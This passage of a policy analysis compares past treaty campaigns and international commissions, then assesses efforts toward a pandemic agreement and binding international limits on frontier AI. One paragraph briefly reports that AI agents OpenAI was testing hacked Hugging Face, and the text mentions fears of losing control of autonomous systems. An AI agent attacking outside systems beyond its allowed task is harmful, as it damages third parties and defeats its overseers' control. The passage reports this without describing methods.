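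**Low military value.** Governments adopted a ban on nuclear weapons even though the states that own them consider them vital, but none of those states joined. Low military value therefore seems to matter less for getting a treaty than for getting a weapon's owners to join it. Explosive weapons fit the same pattern. No army will give up artillery and bombs, and governments that endorse the 2022 declaration agree only to restrict their use in towns or refrain from it "as appropriate". The United States could endorse that wording without changing very much.

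Keith Krause's article *Transnational Civil Society Activism and International Security Politics* (2014) extends the discussion from landmines to Global Zero, a campaign for nuclear disarmament launched in 2008. Buitelaar and Ponzio cite the article when they observe that the most sensitive security questions seem at first to belong to states alone, and they offer the landmine ban as evidence that NGOs can bring about change even there. Global Zero recruited former leaders and generals and tried to persuade the nuclear powers directly, but those powers have not begun negotiating the elimination of nuclear weapons. Including Global Zero in the table would lower the success rate for binding treaties to five in eleven.

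**A committed ministry.** All five binding treaties had at least one government that was willing to spend money and annoy its allies. Sweden did this for lasers, and Britain was among the governments that sponsored the arms trade talks. This is the only one of the five conditions that every successful campaign met. It is clearly not sufficient, because Austria has worked for years on autonomous weapons without a treaty so far, and Ireland's leadership on explosive weapons produced only a declaration. The pattern may also partly reflect ministries' preference for joining campaigns that look likely to win.

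Campaigns can sometimes secure a treaty by leaving a forum that requires consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade treaty at a conference run by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later. This is the strongest evidence that leaving helps, since almost nothing changed except the voting rule. But governments banned blinding lasers by consensus, in the forum that landmine campaigners soon abandoned, and all three major powers later joined. The ban was narrow enough for them to accept because it didn't cover the lasers that armies use for aiming and measuring distance. Leaving a consensus forum also does not guarantee a treaty. Ireland ran the talks on explosive weapons outside the existing forums and deliberately aimed for a declaration rather than a treaty.

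None of the five conditions reliably predicts the result. The failures show that a campaign can have a clear demand, a sympathetic government and a problem with many victims, and still not get a treaty.

### What happened to ideas without a campaign

International commissions offer a different comparison because they usually have distinguished members and detailed proposals but no large NGO coalition. More than thirty commissions, with over 500 members in total, have reported over the decades. Buitelaar and Ponzio examine three and conclude that only those that worked to build support for their ideas saw results, though their evidence does not fit this conclusion neatly.

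In its follow-up plan, the 1995 Commission on Global Governance called for a world conference in 1998, ratification of its decisions by 2000, and pressure from civil society throughout. The commission did not say who should lead, and the conference never took place. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, wrote that the commission's report became "almost a byword for wishful thinking". But some of its ideas resurfaced later. Buitelaar and Ponzio trace the Global Compact, a UN initiative for responsible business that began in 2000, to the commission's argument that companies share responsibility for global governance.

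Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty in 2000, after NATO had intervened in Kosovo without clear authority from the Security Council. The commission concentrated on the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other countries may have to act when a state cannot or will not protect its own people from atrocities. Canada kept promoting the idea after the commission's report appeared, and governments accepted a version of it at the UN's 2005 World Summit. To win that agreement, its supporters quietly dropped a proposal that the Security Council's permanent members should limit their use of the veto. After the summit, governments failed to act on the atrocities in Darfur, and in 2011 critics accused NATO of using the principle as a pretext for regime change in Libya.

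The third case most directly undermines the argument about follow-up. Kofi Annan appointed a High-Level Panel in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq. It made 101 recommendations and had no clear plan for pursuing them, yet two of them led to new UN bodies, the Human Rights Council and the Peacebuilding Commission. Annan had included many of the panel's proposals in his own report, and the 2005 summit gave governments a deadline for deciding. A powerful sponsor and a deadline seem to have mattered more than the panel's own planning. The landmine campaign also had a powerful sponsor, Axworthy, and a deadline, his December 1997 signing date.

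The Assembly's president put one of the new bodies, the Human Rights Council, to a majority vote in March 2006, and it passed despite American opposition. Negotiators sought broad agreement on the other, the Peacebuilding Commission, and in the process they removed its role in preventing conflicts and limited it to giving advice.

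## Attempts on pandemics and advanced AI

Together First, the campaign that commissioned Daws, also included a stronger Peacebuilding Commission among the ten reforms it put to governments in spring 2020. It timed the list for the UN's 75th anniversary that September. According to UNA-UK's *Together First launches new report*, the campaign consulted policymakers and experts, then picked the ideas closest to a "tipping point", where a concerted campaign could succeed in the foreseeable future. Because it chose targets it thought it could win, the list is a fairly favourable test of its method.

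### What became of Together First's ten ideas

| Proposal in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A UN champion for civil society | The Secretary-General left it out of his 2021 agenda |
| A UN youth council | The agenda proposed a stronger youth office instead, which the General Assembly created in 2022 |
| Senior appointments on merit | The 2024 summit strengthened earlier wording against states' monopolies on top posts |
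| Accountability for states that breach environmental limits | UNA-UK's summary of the agenda mentions nothing similar |
| A Security Council that "acts or gets out of the way" | In 2022 the General Assembly agreed to hold a debate after every veto |
| A stronger Peacebuilding Commission | The agenda supported it, and the 2024 summit promised a review of the UN's peace work |
| People-centred peacekeeping | UNA-UK's summary of the agenda mentions nothing similar |
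| A joint approach to climate and security | Governments cut the link from the 2024 text |
| A ban on killer robots | Talks continue without a treaty |
| A ban on nuclear weapons | In force since January 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |

Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021, after governments had asked for recommendations in their anniversary declaration. In its *UN Briefing*, UNA-UK welcomed several recommendations that echoed the campaign's proposals, and said that a Summit of the Future, which Guterres now proposed, had been a key part of its lobbying.

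The proposal for a civil society champion did worse. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian co-founder of Together First, had led an online consultation for Our Common Agenda that drew more than 520 proposals from participants in 147 countries. UNA-UK's *Civil society can push for action on Our Common Agenda* (2021) reports that the champion was among the top proposals and that more than 50 governments had endorsed it. Guterres suggested a contact point for civil society in each UN body instead. NGOs and sympathetic governments had agreed on a reform but failed to persuade the Secretary-General, although Daws expects such coalitions to find allies among UN officials.

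At the summit in September 2024, governments adopted the non-binding Pact for the Future. They weakened the two ideas in the agenda most relevant to global catastrophic risks, which were Guterres's proposals for an envoy for future generations and an emergency platform that would start automatically in a large crisis. According to GNDR, a network of NGOs working on disasters, the pact promised only to explore appointing an envoy and to consider how to strengthen the response to global shocks.

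Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* reports that early drafts of the pact linked climate change to security, but Russia and other large emerging economies objected. Governments could agree only to repeat earlier commitments on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security, an American legal forum. Enyseh Teimory, UNA-UK's head of policy, says in CIVICUS's *While the Pact for the Future has fallen short* that the goal had shrunk from transforming the UN to safeguarding what existed. Teimory still counted the wording on senior appointments and on women candidates for Secretary-General as victories.

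The nuclear ban is the only proposal on the list that became a binding treaty, and governments had adopted it three years before Together First listed it. Liechtenstein led the work on vetoes, and the General Assembly accepted its proposal two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. UNA-UK says that UN reports reflected the campaign's priorities, which is true of several of them. But that is much weaker than evidence that the campaign changed a particular government's position.

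### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments have gone further on pandemics. In November 2020 Charles Michel, who chaired the meetings of European Union leaders, proposed a pandemic treaty. On 30 March 2021 more than twenty heads of state and government joined Michel and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), in publicly calling for one. They included the leaders of Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and South Korea, but not those of the United States, China or Russia.

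Heads of government started this coalition, and no NGO alliance comparable to the landmine campaign had been demanding a pandemic treaty. Once talks began, groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières and Third World Network mostly tried to influence the treaty's contents, especially on poorer countries' access to vaccines.

In December 2021, WHO's members set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, but a year later a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. The United States took no part; President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO and from the negotiations that January. The withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026.

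The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not bind any country yet. It cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. So governments have backed a binding text without having to decide whether to sign it.

The annex is difficult because a country that finds a dangerous virus is supposed to share samples and genetic data at once, but the vaccines that companies develop from them come months later. Rich countries may then keep most of the early doses, as they did during COVID-19. Under the main text, participating manufacturers should aim to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as donations. Negotiators have to turn this into terms that governments, laboratories and companies will accept.

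The Assembly was due to consider the annex in May 2026, but negotiators had not finished it. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, asked leaders to help the world "finish what it started". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and what a country must do after detecting one. They had moved closer but had not reached consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to rush. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which generally supports developing countries' demands and would probably prefer a late annex to a weak one.

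Others were more worried about time. One of the original agreement's architects warned that delays could endanger the process (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, returned to help lead the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Governments then recommitted to finishing the annex for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

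### Did COVID-19 or a coalition move governments?

The timing strongly suggests that COVID-19 prompted governments' interest in a pandemic treaty. Experts had warned about pandemics for decades without getting a treaty, and the leaders called for one a year into the worst pandemic in a century. The coalition of leaders cannot explain why so many governments suddenly cared, because COVID-19 had also created the coalition.

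But a shock does not determine how governments respond. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and led to reviews and reforms, but no new treaty. After COVID-19, governments could have only amended WHO's existing health regulations, but they also negotiated a treaty. Michel, Tedros and the governments that joined them probably deserve credit for pursuing a treaty and for keeping the talks going after most voters had lost interest.

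COVID-19 also divided governments. In 2020 Trump first announced that the United States would leave WHO, complaining about how it had handled the outbreak. Poorer countries came to distrust promises about vaccines, which is a large part of why the annex is late. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, calls the pandemic a cautionary tale. It points out that provisions on fair access and lasting finance are missing from the agreement or not binding.

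### Campaigns for binding limits on AI

Campaigners on advanced AI want governments to act before a comparable disaster. They worry mainly about "frontier" models, the most capable systems at any given time. They fear, among other things, that terrorists could use such models to design a pathogen and that people could lose control of autonomous systems.

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, three nonprofits launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI 'Red Lines' by 2026* names them as the French centre CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that no government should permit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end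 of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. On 23 November 2026, Guterres was still urging governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

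A more detailed plan came from Canada. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed a treaty in two parts for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The convention would set out principles and institutions, and separate protocols would add specific duties, as in the UN climate talks. The first protocol would sort AI into four tiers:

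- low-risk systems, which would need no international rules;
- higher-risk systems, which governments would license under common standards;
- very high-risk systems, which only a joint international laboratory could build;
- extremely dangerous systems, which nobody could build until adequate safety measures existed.

A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, which would suit middle powers, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues say it should eventually apply to every country. Otherwise a developer could go to a country that hasn't joined and build what the protocol forbids.

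The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It requires countries that join to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, reports 44 signatory states by December 2025. Governments could accept the treaty fairly easily because it leaves out national defence and does not limit how powerful a model companies may train.

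### Which governments have backed limits

Several governments took up the issue in the autumn of 2026:

| Government | Who spoke for it | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway | President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre | A declaration calling for control of frontier AI models |
| Singapore | Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan | Exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards |
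| Türkiye | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | A common international legal framework |
| Barbados | Prime Minister Mia Mottley | A summit on AI safety, held with the UN in Bridgetown |

The declaration led by Finland and Norway has the widest support. Aguirre (2026) says in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that 22 countries adopted it, and summarises it as saying that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO that wants much stricter limits. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that the European Union also signed, and that the text calls for binding international oversight of frontier models. Finland's communications minister later said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the declaration (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric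 and well-governed*).

Balakrishnan, the only foreign minister in the table, said only that governments must "explore all options", including a convention. The others are presidents and prime ministers, who can commit a whole government more easily than a foreign minister can. Neither Garekar nor Xinhua reports that any of these governments offered to host treaty negotiations, as Canada did for landmines.

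The supporters also want different things. Aguirre asks governments to halt the most dangerous lines of research, especially the use of AI to improve itself. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late for a halt, and asked instead for testing, limits and common rules. Participants at Bridgetown called for human control of frontier AI, but also for shared pools of computer chips so that poorer countries could build and use AI themselves. Offering access may attract more governments to a treaty, but it makes the campaign's message much more complicated than a demand to ban a weapon.

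### The American and Chinese positions

According to Aguirre, Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Wilkinson and colleagues had explained that March that the United States sees little reason to restrain AI companies by treaty, because it is home to many of the largest ones and can regulate them itself if it chooses.

China has been publicly friendlier to international institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Balakrishnan attributed China's determination to its history, saying it had missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation and did not intend to miss another chance. Garekar mentions early efforts to set up an American-Chinese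 dialogue on AI safety. Supporting a new organisation or a dialogue would place China, at most, at the stage of accepting talks.

### Does the landmine method fit AI?

The main objection to an AI treaty among middle powers is that it would leave out most of the danger, as the nuclear ban does. Only a few companies build frontier models, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most frontier development, so campaigners might achieve more by bringing them slightly closer together than by getting a hundred other countries to sign a treaty.

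Both governments also expect AI to bring military and economic power. Canada's army could give up mines without losing a war, but leaders in Washington and Beijing fear that whoever falls behind in AI may never catch up. AI also involves far more money than mines did. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest 527 billion dollars in 2026, while the EU had allocated one billion euros to enforcing its AI law.

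Verification would also be harder, because a model is a file that somebody can copy, whereas inspectors can watch an army blow up its mines. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, so inspectors might be able to count chips and measure electricity use without examining the model. That would address part of China's objection, though it would miss dangerous uses of models that companies had already trained.

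Advanced AI also has few victims whom campaigners can photograph, though the ban on blinding lasers showed that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. The clearest warning so far came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The UN's scientific panel on AI said that safeguards were "unravelling". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The landmine campaign never had this kind of help from manufacturers, but the companies' requests fall well short of the limits that AI campaigners want.

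Concern about AI is wide among politicians. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also called for international red lines (Stanciuc (2026), *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Speeches are a rough guide to what voters worry about, but leaders risk very little by making them. Governments can also go against public opinion, as Spain and Japan have by staying outside the nuclear ban, which most of their voters support.

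AI companies need things from middle powers, which gives those states one advantage they lacked on landmines and nuclear weapons. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips need. Europe is also a large market, and Aguirre wants every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. A group of states could do this without American or Chinese consent.

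It is unclear whether these governments would use that power. The Netherlands has restricted sales of ASML's machines to China, but under American pressure. Restricting sales to American companies would mean confronting the ally that protects the Netherlands. Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle powers mostly want access to frontier AI and are reluctant to regulate it strictly. The United States has also organised a partnership on chips and supply chains, Pax Silica, which gives member countries another reason not to provoke Washington.

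### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits and clearer principles will not overcome these obstacles. Rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis, such as a failure of the financial system or the loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction too damaging. They want governments to prepare for the opportunity such a crisis might create, though they do not want one to happen.

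Their argument draws on three past crises. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear emergencies, despite the Cold War. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international banking rules and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. In 2017, WannaCry, software that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain improved its defences afterwards, but little international regulation followed because no institution had the authority to lead.

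They infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for coordinating a response already exist. COVID-19 failed to meet several of these conditions, since governments disputed its origins, politicised the science and competed for vaccines.

The Hugging Face attack did not meet these conditions very well either, because it did not hurt the major powers equally and no international body was ready to take charge. The attack led to warnings and speeches at the UN, while the American president continued to reject international rules. A larger AI crisis could have the same result, because each power might blame the other or decide it needed to develop AI faster.

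The case for crises has the same weakness as Daws's case for coalitions. Wilkinson and colleagues include COVID-19 and mention climate change as another disappointment, but they do not count how many crises led to nothing. In their best example of preparation, which did not involve a crisis, American officials drafted a plan to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration years before governments were ready to accept it. When politics shifted, the draft helped governments agree relatively quickly on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

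A crisis can also help a coalition that is already prepared. Norway was ready to act on cluster munitions when the 2006 war in Lebanon drew attention to them. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar preparation for AI, with draft treaties and agreed red lines that governments can adopt quickly. Campaigners and middle powers could write those drafts now without American or Chinese permission. But a draft that neither power helped write may need many changes before either would sign it.

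Some people who work on these risks expected governments to wait for a disaster before acting. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews that University of Warwick researchers held from late 2019 into 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in government, international bodies, NGOs and companies. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe. In late 2019, a government adviser compared pandemics to the attacks of 11 September 2001, predicting that something would happen and that the need for preparation would seem obvious only afterwards.

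They blamed tight budgets, competition between states and a lack of time more than hostility to the idea. One compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". The experts Ebner and colleagues surveyed in the Geneva project also listed low political priority among the main barriers to acting early on AI. They considered civil society groups among the most trustworthy participants but thought the groups lacked the power to shape results.

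Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees still believed that individuals could make a difference, particularly by choosing the language used early in a debate. One with long UN experience said this rarely works once political positions have hardened. The sample is small, the researchers found many of the participants through personal contacts, and people may overrate their own influence. But one interviewee who lobbied legislators described persuading a senior aide to a member of the US Congress to take one catastrophic risk more seriously. Together they changed a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it. This quiet lobbying worked partly because nobody had a strong reason to object.
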